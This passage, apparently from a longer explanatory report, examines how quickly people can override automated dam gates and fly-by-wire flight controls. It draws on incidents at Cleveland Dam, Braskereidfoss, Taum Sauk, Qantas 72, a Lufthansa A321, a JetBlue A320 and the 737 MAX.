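| 13:46 | The gate is fully open |
| 13:52 | Staff start closing it manually |
| 14:08 | The gate is closed |
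| 14:14 | A rescue team tells the dam's owner that it is starting to search the river |
| 15:04 | A duty officer circulates the first incident report |

Staff therefore started to close the gate 31 minutes after it began to misbehave, and six minutes after it had opened as far as it could. The timeline does not record when they noticed the problem, so diagnosis or the switch to manual control may account for part of the delay. Closing the gate took another 16 minutes. Other accounts put the start of the problem later, at about 13:30 in a staff message sent that afternoon and shortly before 13:40 in the case study. The case study's time would shorten the delay to a little over 12 minutes, which is still several times longer than the operator in the invented example had.

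A gauge just below the dam recorded the flow rising from about 50 to 325 cubic metres a second, and the water level from 1.8 to 4 metres. A witness farther down reported a rise of 3 metres within three minutes. Both figures can be right, because the same flow reaches a higher level in a narrow canyon. Deep water also travels faster than shallow water, so the later part of a surge tends to catch up with the front. As a result, a gate that opens over many minutes can produce a wave that arrives almost at once.

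The water swept at least five people downstream and killed a father and his adult son. Some of the others swam to shore, and firefighters rescued people from a sandbar. Two men climbed about 15 metres up a near-vertical bank by holding on to trees. In parts of the canyon, how quickly people can leave depends on whether they can find a way out, so a siren has to sound before the water starts to rise.

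A week later, Metro Vancouver, the regional authority that owns the dam, said the clearest contributing factor was human error in programming the gate's control system. It later dismissed three employees. The public accounts do not explain the programming error in detail, but errors are known to occur when a gate returns from maintenance to automatic control. The controller may still hold an old target or a test value and start moving the gate toward it as soon as automatic control resumes. Engineers often guard against this by making the controller use the gate's current position as its first target. A travel limit that works independently of the program can also stop the gate if the program is wrong.

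The owner had good reason to expect an accidental opening. In 2001 the gate lowered unexpectedly and trapped four anglers. The owner then replaced the mechanical controls with an automatic electronic system, but in June 2002, while the owner was commissioning it, the gate released water again. A helicopter rescued four anglers stranded on a sandbar, Global News (2020) reported. CTV News traced accidental releases at the dam back to the 1970s.

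After the 2002 release, the owner added a river gauge, duplicate sensors for the reservoir level and gate position, more internal alarms, video cameras and signs. It considered a public warning system but rejected one because of technical problems. Nearly all the new equipment was therefore for staff, who had to recognise the problem and act before it could help anyone on the river. The owner installed interim public alarms about six months after the deaths in 2020, so the technical problems cannot have ruled out every kind of warning. It also added fences and an emergency override for the gate, and planned a permanent warning system for 2025 and 2026.

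### Braskereidfoss: three and a half hours that nobody used

If a gate stays shut in a flood, the reservoir fills. The time before water goes over the dam is

spare height × surface area of the reservoir ÷ (inflow − outflow).

A reservoir covering one square kilometre, with 1.8 metres to spare, would overflow after about three and a half hours if inflow exceeded outflow by 140 cubic metres a second. If the difference were twice as large, it would overflow in half the time.

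There was about as much time at Braskereidfoss on the night of 8–9 August 2023, when a storm named Hans flooded much of southern Norway. DNV found that the floodgates had no automatic opening and that nothing was wrong with them. The one automatic gate opened fully, as intended, but it could pass only about a tenth of the water that all five gates could. On the first day, the board chair of the operating company had instead said that gates should have opened automatically and had failed (Euronews, 2023).

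Two maintenance workers checked the dam around midnight, opened the small manual gate, and left at about 00:40 to look after another station. They and the operator on the phone were sure the dam was under control, though one of the operators may have thought someone was staying there. The floodgates were about a fifth open. The water passed its normal maximum at about 02:00 and reached the top of the gate pillars, 1.8 metres higher, at about 05:30. It then ran into the gatehouses and flooded the motors.

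The operators did not notice several alarms that went off during the night, because the storm had caused critical situations at other dams and filled their screens with alarms. The "critically high" alarm gave them no time to act, since it was set to go off when the water reached the pillar tops. The operators believed that it would sound shortly after the water rose 5 centimetres above the normal maximum, which would have given them more than three hours.

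They finally noticed shortly after 06:15 that a generator had stopped. Workers arrived at 06:45 and found the gatehouses under water. They had to wait for another company to bring the keys to a control room. There they raised one floodgate by about 40 centimetres while a cable fire filled the room with smoke. The overflow had also stopped both turbines, which had been passing about 470 cubic metres a second. In the hypothetical reservoir above, losing that much outflow would cut the time to overflow from three and a half hours to 49 minutes. The earth section of the dam gave way at 16:30, but nobody was injured.

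The gates could have handled the flood. Together they could pass about 2,600 cubic metres a second at the normal maximum level, and the river upstream was carrying 1,905 at 06:00. DNV declined to blame the operators, because preventing an overflow depended entirely on one person at the operations centre opening the gates. That seems fair, since the shift pattern included two 16-hour shifts with eight hours between them, and a 1992 study had already warned that nobody would be able to raise the floodgates once water topped the pillars.

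The rule for staffing the dam was also flawed, because it used the river's current flow instead of the forecast. It required people on site once the river reached 1,800 cubic metres a second. If the flow rose steadily between the midnight and 06:00 readings, it passed that figure shortly before 04:00, when roads were flooding. The previous afternoon, the company had forecast a possible peak of 2,000, so a rule based on the forecast would have kept the midnight crew at the dam.

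### Taum Sauk: pumping on a false reading

Taum Sauk in Missouri stores energy by pumping water to a hilltop reservoir and letting it run back down through turbines. No river feeds the reservoir, so it can overflow only if the pumps run too long or heavy rain falls when it is full. On 14 December 2005 the pumps ran too long and water went over the wall. The bank beneath the wall eroded, and the reservoir emptied in about 25 minutes. The flood injured a family of five in the park below, according to Courthouse News, but killed nobody.

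*Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006), an investigation for the US energy regulator, reports that the main level sensors sat in a plastic pipe that was not anchored to the reservoir wall. The owner had wanted to avoid making holes in a new liner. The current from the pumps bent the pipe and pulled the sensors upwards, and by 13 December they read about 1.3 metres too low.

An operator at a remote control centre stopped the last pump by hand at 05:15, when the display showed the water a metre below the lowest part of the wall, but water had been flowing over that part since about 05:07. The operator made little difference because both the operator and the automatic cut-off relied on the same wrong water-level reading.

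Two backup probes should have stopped the pumps when the water touched them. The table lists their heights relative to the lowest part of the wall.

| | As first installed in 2004 | As found after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Lower probe | 30 cm below | About 12 cm above |
| Upper probe | 24 cm below | About 21 cm above |
| Needed to stop the pumps | Either probe wet | Both probes wet for 60 seconds |

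With one pump running, the water rose about 30 centimetres every 15 minutes. The original arrangement would have stopped the pump at about 04:52, a quarter of an hour before the overflow began. The later one could not have stopped it before about 05:18, and the dam started to fail at about 05:15. The height of the probes mattered far more than the 60-second delay, during which the water would rise only 2 centimetres. An internal email suggests that staff had chosen the probe levels to keep waves from stopping the pumps unnecessarily. They apparently did not know that 33 sections of the wall were lower than the upper probe.

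Staff had seen signs of trouble in late September, when two of them climbed on top of their vehicle to look over the wall and found the water within 10 centimetres of the top, higher than the controls indicated. The company added a correction to the readings and later lowered the cut-off by 60 centimetres. These changes would have been enough if the error had stayed the same, but the pipe kept moving. On the evening before the breach, the reading stayed flat for 12 minutes while two pumps should have raised the water by about 60 centimetres. A check that the level rises when the pumps are running would have caught this, as would a comparison with a pressure gauge in the power plant, which had read 1.3 metres higher the previous morning when the pumps were off.

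Commercial pressure probably reduced the margin. According to the Southeast Missourian, employees told the Associated Press that the company filled the reservoir as high as it could because every foot of water was worth money.

### Teesta III: minutes of notice for a distant flood

In October 2023 a glacial lake in the Indian state of Sikkim burst and sent a flood down the Teesta valley, killing dozens of people and destroying the Teesta III dam. The dam's staff reportedly had only minutes of warning and could not open the gates in time. The lake was about 60 kilometres upstream, so at an assumed 8 metres a second the water would have taken about two hours to arrive. Most of that time would therefore have passed before the staff knew about the flood.

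A working sensor at the lake, linked directly to the dam and the towns below it, could have recovered much of that time. Opening the gates might not have saved the dam from a flood of that size, but many people can climb out of a valley in two hours. Automatic gates that respond only to the level of their own reservoir would have helped very little, because that level does not change until the flood arrives.

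### Warnings and limits on gate speed

*Drum gates are complex mechanical systems* advises owners to install public warning systems and keep in close contact with rescue services and communities downstream. For operators, it suggests alarms based on how fast the reservoir level is changing, which can reveal an accidental opening well before the level itself looks abnormal. At a large dam, however, the level falls slowly. A release of 275 cubic metres a second would take about six minutes to lower a one-square-kilometre reservoir by 10 centimetres, so a sensor on the gate would detect the opening much sooner.

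A siren should sound before any gate movement that would raise the river quickly, but not before small adjustments. At a dam like Cleveland, where the gate moved almost continuously for part of the year, people would soon learn to ignore a siren that sounded every time. The siren also needs its own trigger, such as a gauge just below the dam. If it depends on the program that moves the gate, the same error can open the gate and keep the siren silent.

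Many hydropower licences limit how fast the river may rise or fall, often to protect fish, and the same kind of limit can protect people. In the invented example, the bathers noticed the rise at 10 centimetres and needed 4 minutes to get out before it reached 30. They would be safe without a siren if the river rose by no more than 20 centimetres in 4 minutes, or 5 centimetres a minute. The gate would then take 40 minutes to open instead of 20, and the operator would have 6 minutes to stop it instead of 3.

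The limit on gate speed needs an exception for sudden floods, when a slow gate can be dangerous. The limit would hardly have mattered at Braskereidfoss, where the operators could have taken an hour to open the gates and still had time to spare. But after a glacial lake bursts, staff may have to open all the gates at once and accept the surge, with the sirens already sounding. Where possible, the limit should also be built into the gate's hardware, for example with a narrow valve or a slow motor, because a programming error can remove a limit that exists only in software.

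### Independent sensors and gates that open by themselves

Extra sensors help only if they don't fail together. Taum Sauk started with three level sensors, but all of them were in the same loose pipe, and the controller used their average. A vote among the three, like the one that blocks false turbine trips, would also have given the wrong level. A better backup measures something different in a different place and triggers at a height based on a survey of the lowest point on the dam. Hendron and colleagues note that normally one sensor raises an alarm and a second stops the equipment if the level keeps rising. At Taum Sauk the alarm came from the upper probe, so it could give no advance notice.

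DNV recommended that Braskereidfoss get an automatic regulator that opens the floodgates if the water rises above its normal maximum level and the operations centre does not act. This kind of human-on-the-loop control suits the dam well because the operators would have plenty of time to veto a false signal, and the regulator could open the gates slowly enough to avoid a surge. But the regulator could also open the gates by mistake, much as automatic reactor protection can start when it isn't needed, so it should rely on more than one level sensor.

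Because the regulator would not work with its motors under water, DNV also recommended a separate means of raising the gates and better flood protection for the gatehouses and the power station. The dam's emergency generator, which stood 4 metres below the top of the dam, also flooded.

The most reliable backup is a fixed spillway, which has no moving parts. It is a low section of the dam where water can run over, built to withstand the flow. Hendron and colleagues conclude that a spillway able to carry the output of both pumps would have prevented the Taum Sauk failure. The pumps could deliver about 170 cubic metres a second. Water a metre deep flows over a spillway at roughly 2 cubic metres a second for each metre of its length, so about 85 metres of the 2-kilometre dam would have been enough.

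By the same calculation, gates are more practical than a fixed spillway on a large river. Braskereidfoss would need a spillway about 950 metres long to pass 1,900 cubic metres a second at that depth, while its three floodgates can pass more than that through a combined width of 60 metres. Most river dams therefore have to rely on moving parts, although a short fixed spillway can still give operators more time by slowing the rise in water level.

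### The case for and against leaving a dam unattended

Automatic control is better than people at small, constant adjustments. An operator working the Cleveland gate by hand through a wet winter would have to move it day and night, and would also make mistakes. Remote operation also lets a company keep trained staff on watch around the clock, which few companies could afford to do at every dam. Hafslund Eco runs more than 80 power stations from two operations centres. Before 2005, an alarm at Braskereidfoss went to a duty officer at home, who might be asleep.

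A storm can overload a shared operations centre because many dams need attention at once. Suppose an operator watches 20 dams, and each needs five minutes an hour during a flood. That is 100 minutes of work in every hour, so some alarms will go unanswered even if the operator makes no mistakes. Staffing based on an ordinary night does not account for this. DNV proposes sending the most serious alarms directly to the duty staff as well as the centre. This would restore some of what the company gave up when it ended the home duty system, and it is much cheaper than posting someone at every dam.

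People on site can also see what the instruments miss. The two employees at Taum Sauk learned more by looking over the wall than the control centres did from their displays, but nobody was there on the morning the reservoir failed. Staff should therefore be at the dam when a serious flood is forecast, as the guide on drum gates suggests, and they should get there before the roads become impassable.

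Workers on site can't be relied on to stop a gate quickly if they all have other jobs. Workers were doing maintenance at Cleveland Dam when its gate opened, and it still took about half an hour for anyone to start closing it. During work on a gate or its controls, one person should do nothing but watch the gate and the river, and should have a stop control that bypasses the program and a way to sound the siren. The owner chooses when to do the maintenance, so it can also clear the river first.

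## Can pilots override a fly-by-wire aircraft, and how fast?

Pilots can disconnect the autopilot of a fly-by-wire airliner in about a second, but their control movements still go through the flight-control computers. If those computers act on false data, the pilots may have to push harder or switch off equipment, depending on the aircraft. In 2008 a Qantas captain pulled back on his stick as soon as the nose dropped, and the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. In 2014 a Lufthansa crew could not stop a falsely triggered stall protection until they switched off two of the three air data sources.

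### From the stick to the control surface

In older aircraft, cables and rods run from the pilot's controls to the control surfaces, or to the hydraulic actuators that move them. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, sensors measure how far the pilot has moved the stick and send the result to several computers. The computers treat this signal as a request. Many times a second, they compare it with the aircraft's measured motion, calculate where each surface should be, and send commands to the actuators.

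The elevators are hinged surfaces on the tail that raise and lower the nose. Aerodynamic force grows with the square of the speed, so a given elevator angle produces about four times as much force at 300 knots as at 150. A pilot whose stick is linked directly to the elevators has to allow for this. On an Airbus in normal operation, the stick instead commands a load factor, which is the lift on the aircraft divided by its weight. With the stick centred, the computers hold about 1 g, so the flight path stays straight. If the pilot commands 1.5 g, the computers move the elevators until the accelerometers measure 1.5 g, whatever the speed.

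A control law is the set of rules that turns stick movements into surface movements. Airbus airliners have three main ones.

| Control law | What the stick requests in pitch | What limits the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | A load factor | Limits on load, bank, pitch, speed and angle of attack |
| Alternate | Usually a load factor | The load limit remains, but the pilot can stall the aircraft |
| Direct | An elevator angle | Nothing, and the pilot also has to trim by hand |

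The computers switch automatically to a simpler control law when they lose too many sensors or other computers to apply the normal one. Pilots can also force the change by switching equipment off.

### Hard limits and soft limits

Envelope protection is software that keeps an aircraft within set limits of angle, speed and load. In Airbus normal law the limits are hard, so no stick movement can take the aircraft past them. With the flaps retracted, the load factor stays between −1 and 2.5 g and the bank angle below 67 degrees. Holding height in a turn takes a load factor of 1/cos(bank angle), which is about 2.5 g at 67 degrees, so the two limits coincide.

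Another hard limit applies to the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Above a threshold angle, the position of the Airbus stick sets the angle of attack instead of the load factor, and pulling the stick all the way back gives the largest angle the computers allow. If the pilot lets go, the nose drops until the angle returns to the threshold.

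Boeing chose soft limits for the 777 and 787. As the aircraft gets too slow or too fast, the control column becomes harder to move in the dangerous direction. If the aircraft banks beyond about 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back to reduce the bank. A pilot who uses enough force can exceed any of these limits, and could then stall the aircraft or overload its wings.

Hard limits save time in an emergency. If an alarm warns of a mountain ahead, an Airbus pilot can pull the stick all the way back at once, and the computers will hold the aircraft just short of a stall. A Boeing pilot has to find that point by feel and hold the aircraft there.

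Hard limits also block some pilot mistakes. In 2009, ice clogged the speed sensors of an Air France A330 over the Atlantic, and the computers switched to alternate law, which has no hard limit on angle of attack. One pilot kept pulling the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. Normal law would probably have prevented the stall.

*Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014), by the French accident investigation bureau BEA, concerns a calmer case. An Air France A321 approaching Paris in 2012 lost speed without the crew noticing until the protection triggered, and it landed undamaged. This is good evidence for having envelope protection, but a soft limit might have worked as well, because hard and soft limits differ only when a pilot pushes against them.

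The case for soft limits is that damaging an aircraft is sometimes better than hitting the ground. Airliners have to carry 2.5 g in service and survive 3.75 g for at least three seconds. In the dive from the F-16 example, at 30 degrees and 200 metres a second, pulling up at 2.5 g loses about 350 metres of height, compared with about 190 at 3.75 g. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747, an older design without computer limits, fell about 30,000 feet and pulled out at around 5 g. The recovery bent the wings and tore off parts of the tail, but everyone survived.

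Soft limits also help if stall protection activates by mistake. The pilot can override it immediately without knowing which sensor has failed, whereas on an aircraft with hard limits the pilot first has to work out how to switch the protection off.

Choosing between a hard and a soft limit requires comparing how often the protection activates wrongly with how often a frightened pilot would override it when it was right. Accident records can't settle this, because both kinds of aircraft crash very rarely and differ in many other ways. The soft limit does have a clear advantage for overriding in time, because the pilot's natural response is also the override.

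### Ways to take back control

The table lists the main ways pilots can take authority back from the computers. The times are rough estimates for the physical action and exclude the time needed to diagnose the problem.

| What the pilot does | Time | What it achieves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses the autopilot disconnect button | 1 second | Stops the autopilot's commands | The pilot has to fly by hand, and envelope protection stays on |
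| Moves the stick or column the other way | 1 second | Works within the limits, and beyond them on a Boeing | Has little or no effect against a hard limit |
| Switches off one flight-control computer | A few seconds | Removes that computer's faulty commands | The remaining computers may use the same false data |
| Switches off two of the three air data units on an Airbus | Several seconds | Forces alternate law and removes the angle-of-attack protection | The pilot can stall the aircraft and has only one source of air data |
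| Uses the disconnect switch for the 777's primary flight computers | A few seconds | Forces direct control and removes all envelope protection | The autopilot is unavailable and handling is less consistent |

The fastest actions remove the least automation. Pilots can disconnect the autopilot or pull on the stick without knowing what has gone wrong, but to switch off air data they need knowledge that the panel doesn't provide. The buttons are labelled with the names of the units, and there is no note beside them that switching off two will remove the stall protection.

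Airbus aircraft have no single switch that selects a simpler control law. Such a switch would save time on diagnosis, but pilots might use it when the protection was working correctly and would then have to avoid a stall themselves. For hard limits, a conspicuous switch with strict instructions seems a reasonable compromise, like the inhibit switch for the reactor valves.

None of these methods works if the actuators lose hydraulic pressure. On 4 August 2026 an Air India A320neo flying from Phuket to Delhi lost nearly 300 feet, and around 20 people were injured. *Airbus Probe Finds System Faults Behind Air India's Mid-Flight Altitude Drop* (Outlook Business, 2026) reports preliminary Airbus findings that all three hydraulic systems failed within about a second of one another and that the aircraft lost its elevators for about four seconds. The first officer pushed the stick fully forward,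 but the elevators did not respond immediately. A simpler control law would not have helped in those four seconds, because the computers had no working actuators to command. India's accident investigators have yet to establish the cause.

### Qantas flight 72: a false reading passes the filter

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data inertial reference units began sending brief false values, or spikes. These units supply the aircraft's computers with readings such as speed, height and angle of attack. In its final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) traced the upset that followed to a gap in the flight-control software.

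The computers normally compared the angles of attack from all three units, then used the average of units 1 and 2. If the value from unit 1 or unit 2 suddenly differed from the others, the computers ignored it and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked well for a single spike, but if another spike arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers treated it as valid, as FlightGlobal explained.

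The table shows the problem with invented numbers. The true angle is 2 degrees throughout, and units 2 and 3 report it correctly.

| Time | Angle from unit 1 | Angle the computers use |
|---|---|---|
| Before the spikes | 2° | 2° |
| 0.0 seconds | 50° | 2°, from memory |
| 0.5 seconds | 2° | 2°, from memory |
| 1.2 seconds | 50° | 26°, the average of 50° and 2° |

At 26 degrees the wing would be far past its stall angle, so the computers would push the nose down. If they had used the middle value from the three units, they would have excluded the spike, since the other two units still read 2 degrees.

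The crew had some notice that something was wrong. The autopilot disconnected two seconds after the false data began, and the captain took manual control. Stall and overspeed warnings then sounded repeatedly, although the aircraft was unlikely to be both too slow and too fast. The captain's own display was unreliable, so he used the standby instruments and the other pilot's display. About two minutes after the autopilot disconnected, the nose dropped.

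The captain immediately pulled back on the stick. According to the ATSB, the control system did not respond for about two seconds, during which the aircraft fell about 150 feet. It then responded normally, and he recovered the height after a total loss of 690 feet in 23 seconds. A weaker pitch-down came less than three minutes later. The stick again had no effect for at least two seconds, and the aircraft lost 400 feet.

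At least 119 of the 315 people on board suffered injuries, 12 of them serious. The recorder near the middle of the aircraft measured −0.8 g, so people without seat belts accelerated towards the ceiling at 0.8 g relative to the cabin. At that rate they would cover one metre in

√(2 × 1 / (0.8 × 9.8)) ≈ 0.5 seconds.

The stick took four times as long to work. Even a captain who reacted the instant the nose began to drop could not have prevented those injuries to people who weren't wearing belts. At least 60 passengers were seated with their belts unfastened, and only fastened belts would have protected them in time.

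In principle, the crew could have stopped the fault earlier by switching off the air data part of unit 1 during the two minutes before the first pitch-down, but they had no reason to. A message reported a fault in the unit's inertial part, which measures attitude and motion, but nothing identified its air data as faulty. No message before the first pitch-down pointed to a flight-control problem.

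Following the displayed instructions also didn't solve the problem. After the first pitch-down, the crew changed the captain's attitude source to unit 3 and switched one flight-control computer off and on again. But unit 1 could still send false angles of attack to the computers, and the aircraft pitched down again. It then went into alternate law, which probably explains why there wasn't a third pitch-down.

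Eight days after the accident, Airbus issued a procedure for switching off the faulty unit. ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm* records that Airbus amended it in December 2008, because the lights that should confirm the switch-off might not come on, and again in January 2009. An override therefore existed, but the crew could not realistically have found it, since Airbus needed three attempts to write the procedure with engineers on the ground and no alarms sounding.

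Two minutes might have been enough with the later procedure. But the crew would have had to pick out one relevant message from many spurious ones, and the Oak Ridge reactor crews often took minutes to respond to unclear signals.

The lasting fix was new software that no longer used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. It checked each unit for inconsistent or oscillating readings and, if it found a problem, ignored that unit's air data for the rest of the flight. Qantas had the interim version on its A330s by November 2009.

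The ATSB considered the original risk acceptable under the certification rules. It knew of only one such pitch-down in 28 million flight hours, classed the effect as "hazardous", and thought a worse outcome very unlikely. The usual limits are one hazardous failure in 10 million hours and one catastrophic failure in a billion. A rate of one in 28 million meets the hazardous limit but is about 36 times the catastrophic limit, so the conclusion depends heavily on the classification. The true rate is also hard to estimate from one event, and could plausibly have been as high as one in 5 million hours.

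### The Lufthansa A321: two wrong sensors outvote the right one

On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa A321 with 109 people on board was climbing out of Bilbao for Munich. According to AeroInside's *Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao on Nov 5th 2014, loss of 4000 feet* (2015), its left angle-of-attack sensor stuck at 4.2 degrees at about 20,000 feet and a second sensor also stuck, apparently because both had frozen. The A321 has three of these sensors and discards one that disagrees with the other two. This protects against a single bad sensor, as the security company Pen Test Partners explains, but here the two stuck sensors agreed with each other. Using the middle of the three readings would have ignored the Qantas spike, but it would also have given a wrong value here.

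At first the stuck readings did no harm, because 4.2 degrees is a normal angle during a climb. But a wing stalls at a smaller angle as the aircraft gets closer to the speed of sound, so the computers lower the protection threshold as the Mach number rises. The aircraft kept climbing until the threshold fell below the stuck reading. The computers then reacted as if the aircraft were about to stall.

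According to the German accident investigation bureau's *Interim Report* (BFU, 2015), the co-pilot noticed something odd on the speed display shortly before 31,000 feet and disengaged the autopilot. The aircraft began to descend and lost 4,000 feet before the crew stopped the descent about a minute later.

Disengaging the autopilot was a sensible response to an odd display, but the stall protection stayed active because it also works in manual flight. Pulling back on the stick didn't turn it off either, and the captain had to keep pulling to hold the aircraft level while the crew exchanged messages with engineers on the ground. The BFU found that the protection ended only when the pilots switched off two of the three air data units, which put the aircraft into alternate law.

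The crew therefore had an override, but they found it only after the descent had stopped and with help from outside the cockpit. They could take that long because they were high up. At the average rate of the descent, the aircraft would have taken almost seven minutes to lose 27,000 feet and 45 seconds to lose 3,000 feet.

Pen Test Partners also says the incident could have gone differently at a lower altitude. The pilots would have had less time to respond, but sensors stuck at 4.2 degrees would probably not have triggered the protection, because aircraft fly more slowly near the ground and the threshold is higher at lower speeds. Sensors stuck at a larger angle could still have triggered it.

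About a month later, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) required a new emergency procedure. If pulling back on the stick doesn't stop the nose from dropping, the crew should leave one air data unit on and switch off the other two. The computers then can't check the remaining unit's readings against another unit's, so they drop to alternate law.

This procedure works well when time is short because it starts from a symptom the pilots can feel, so they don't need to know which sensors have failed, or even that any have. A crew that has memorised it could plausibly finish in well under a minute, compared with the long exchange of messages in 2014. The pilots still have to recognise the symptom and remember a procedure that almost none of them will ever use.

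Blocked sensors can also keep a protection from acting when it is needed. In November 2008, an A320 crew near Perpignan in France slowed their aircraft at low altitude to test its stall protection. Two of its angle-of-attack sensors had frozen at a low value, so the protection never acted. The aircraft stalled, the computers dropped to direct law, and the automatic trim stopped with the tail set to hold the nose up. The pilots did not trim it back by hand, and all seven people on board died. Simpler control laws give pilots more authority but also more work, and an unexpected change can leave them too little time to do it.

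### The JetBlue A320: a pitch-down that the autopilot corrected

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 was cruising from Cancun to Newark at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped. The A320 lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) text in the unofficial archive NTSB Reports (2025). The crew diverted to Tampa.

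Attention soon turned to the A320's two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which convert commands from the pilots or the autopilot into elevator and aileron movements. The evidence for the explanations offered since then varies widely in strength.

| Claim | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| The autopilot stayed on during the pitch-down | EASA and JetBlue both report it |
| ELAC 2 was faulty | JetBlue reported this from the flight data and replaced the unit |
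| The pitch-down happened as one ELAC took over from the other | The BEA calls this likely, from preliminary data |
| The ELAC's software design contributed | Airbus's preliminary assessment, which the NTSB describes as a possible factor |
| Radiation corrupted the computer's data | Airbus has said that this can happen, but no investigator has confirmed it on this flight |

JetBlue's account comes from a fault report to the US regulator, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*. The autopilot corrected the pitch-down after about four to five seconds, according to the BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*.

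Airbus (2025) announced on 28 November that its analysis of the event had shown that intense solar radiation "may corrupt" data critical to the flight controls. High-energy particles can change a value in a computer's memory, and many reports treated solar radiation as the cause. Nautilus' *Extreme Space Weather Could Delay Your Next Flight* linked the pitch-down to the bright auroras of late 2025, but the strongest solar storm of that autumn came on 11 and 12 November, almost two weeks after the flight. Ordinary cosmic rays could have corrupted the data without a solar storm, though that would be just as hard to prove. The ATSB also considered whether a particle strike had triggered the Qantas fault, but couldn't find enough evidence either way.

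AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that experts disagree about whether radiation or the switchover between computers was the root cause. The two explanations are compatible, because a particle could have corrupted a value, the software could have failed to reject it, and the elevators could have moved before the other computer took over. The article also reports that three passengers are suing JetBlue, Airbus and the equipment maker Thales. They allege that JetBlue already knew of a recurring fault, but no court has tested that claim yet.

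EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (July 2026) still calls the ELAC malfunction a "possible contributing factor" and doesn't mention radiation. The NTSB has not published a probable cause.

### Changing the software on thousands of aircraft

The cause had not yet been established when EASA ordered airlines, on 28 November 2025, to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight. It warned that, in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could overload the aircraft's structure. The order allowed short flights without passengers to a place where mechanics could do the work. Airlines mostly went back to an earlier software version. This took a few hours at most on newer units, while some older aircraft needed new hardware, according to ch-aviation (2025).

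Airbus reported that about 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected and that, by 1 December, fewer than 100 still needed the change. Many aircraft of the same family could keep flying because they didn't have the suspect combination of hardware and software. In *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), the US regulator counted 2,007 aircraft of these types on the US register but estimated that only about 550 might need work. It estimated three hours of labour per aircraft, at a cost of $255, but had no figure for parts and did not include the cost of cancelled flights.

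The order was proportionate even if Airbus turns out to be wrong about radiation, because the earlier software already had a service record, the work was quick, and the fault could have broken an aircraft. However, the absence of further pitch-downs will not prove what caused this one. Such events were already so rare that a year without one would be likely with either version.

The JetBlue pilots could have used the usual overrides, disconnecting the autopilot and pulling back on the stick, but their stick input would have gone through the same pair of computers. Switching off ELAC 2 might have helped if they had known it was about to fail. Nothing in the official accounts indicates that they had any useful warning, and the autopilot corrected the problem within about five seconds.

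A pilot would have needed much of that time to notice the movement, grip the stick and respond. By then the autopilot might already have been raising the nose, and a hard pull on top of its correction could have thrown people about again. The crew could not have found a better override in time, and leaving the autopilot on was probably their best option. In EASA's worst case, where the elevator movement itself overloads the structure, the damage could happen before anyone touched the controls.

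## What went wrong with the time pilots were assumed to have on the 737 MAX?

The Boeing 737 MAX is only partly fly-by-wire. Cables run from the control column to the hydraulic actuators that move the elevators, so pilots can raise or lower the nose without a computer. But software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could move another part of the tail repeatedly without pilot input. Boeing relied on pilots to stop MCAS if it activated by mistake, and assumed they would do so within seconds. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights. Both crews lost control, and all 346 people on board the two planes died.

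### How MCAS moved the tail

The horizontal stabiliser is the small wing at the tail that carries the elevators. Pilots set the angle of the nose with the elevators, then trim, or balance, the aircraft by tilting the whole stabiliser so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the column. On the 737, they can trim with thumb switches that run an electric motor, or by turning a large wheel beside their seats. The stabiliser is much bigger than the elevators and can overpower them if it is badly out of trim.

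The MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack, and Boeing added MCAS to counter this. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes the original design, which worked roughly as follows.

1. MCAS was active only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps fully retracted.
2. If the measured angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS trimmed the nose down for up to about ten seconds.
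3. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement at any time with their thumb switches.
4. If they did so and the reading was still too high, MCAS trimmed the nose down again five seconds after they released the switches.
5. When the reading fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight and alternated between them. MCAS could activate any number of times.

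Pilots could interrupt MCAS with the thumb switches. They could also inhibit it with two cut-out switches between their seats, which disconnected the electric motor, but this disabled the thumb switches too and left only the hand wheel. They couldn't veto MCAS because it gave no notice before it acted.

Most pilots didn't know MCAS existed, because Boeing had persuaded the FAA to approve leaving it out of the manual. The first signs of a false activation were a turning trim wheel, a heavier column and a dropping nose. The wheel alone was a weak sign, since an older program also turns it during normal manual flight.

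### How far the stabiliser could move

MCAS could originally move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The increase made sense when MCAS activated correctly, because at half the speed the stabiliser has to move about four times as far to have the same effect.

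A false activation also became about four times as large. If the stabiliser moves 2.5 degrees in nine seconds, that is about 0.28 degrees a second. A pilot who stops it after four seconds has to undo 1.1 degrees, while one who takes ten seconds has to undo all 2.5.

The total then depends on how much the pilots correct between activations. After n full activations, the stabiliser is out of trim by

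n × (2.5 degrees − the correction after each activation).

| Correction after each activation | After one | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| Half of it | 1.25° | 2.5° | 3.75° |
| One-fifth of it | 2° | 4° | 6° |
| Almost none | 2.5° | 5° | 7.5° |

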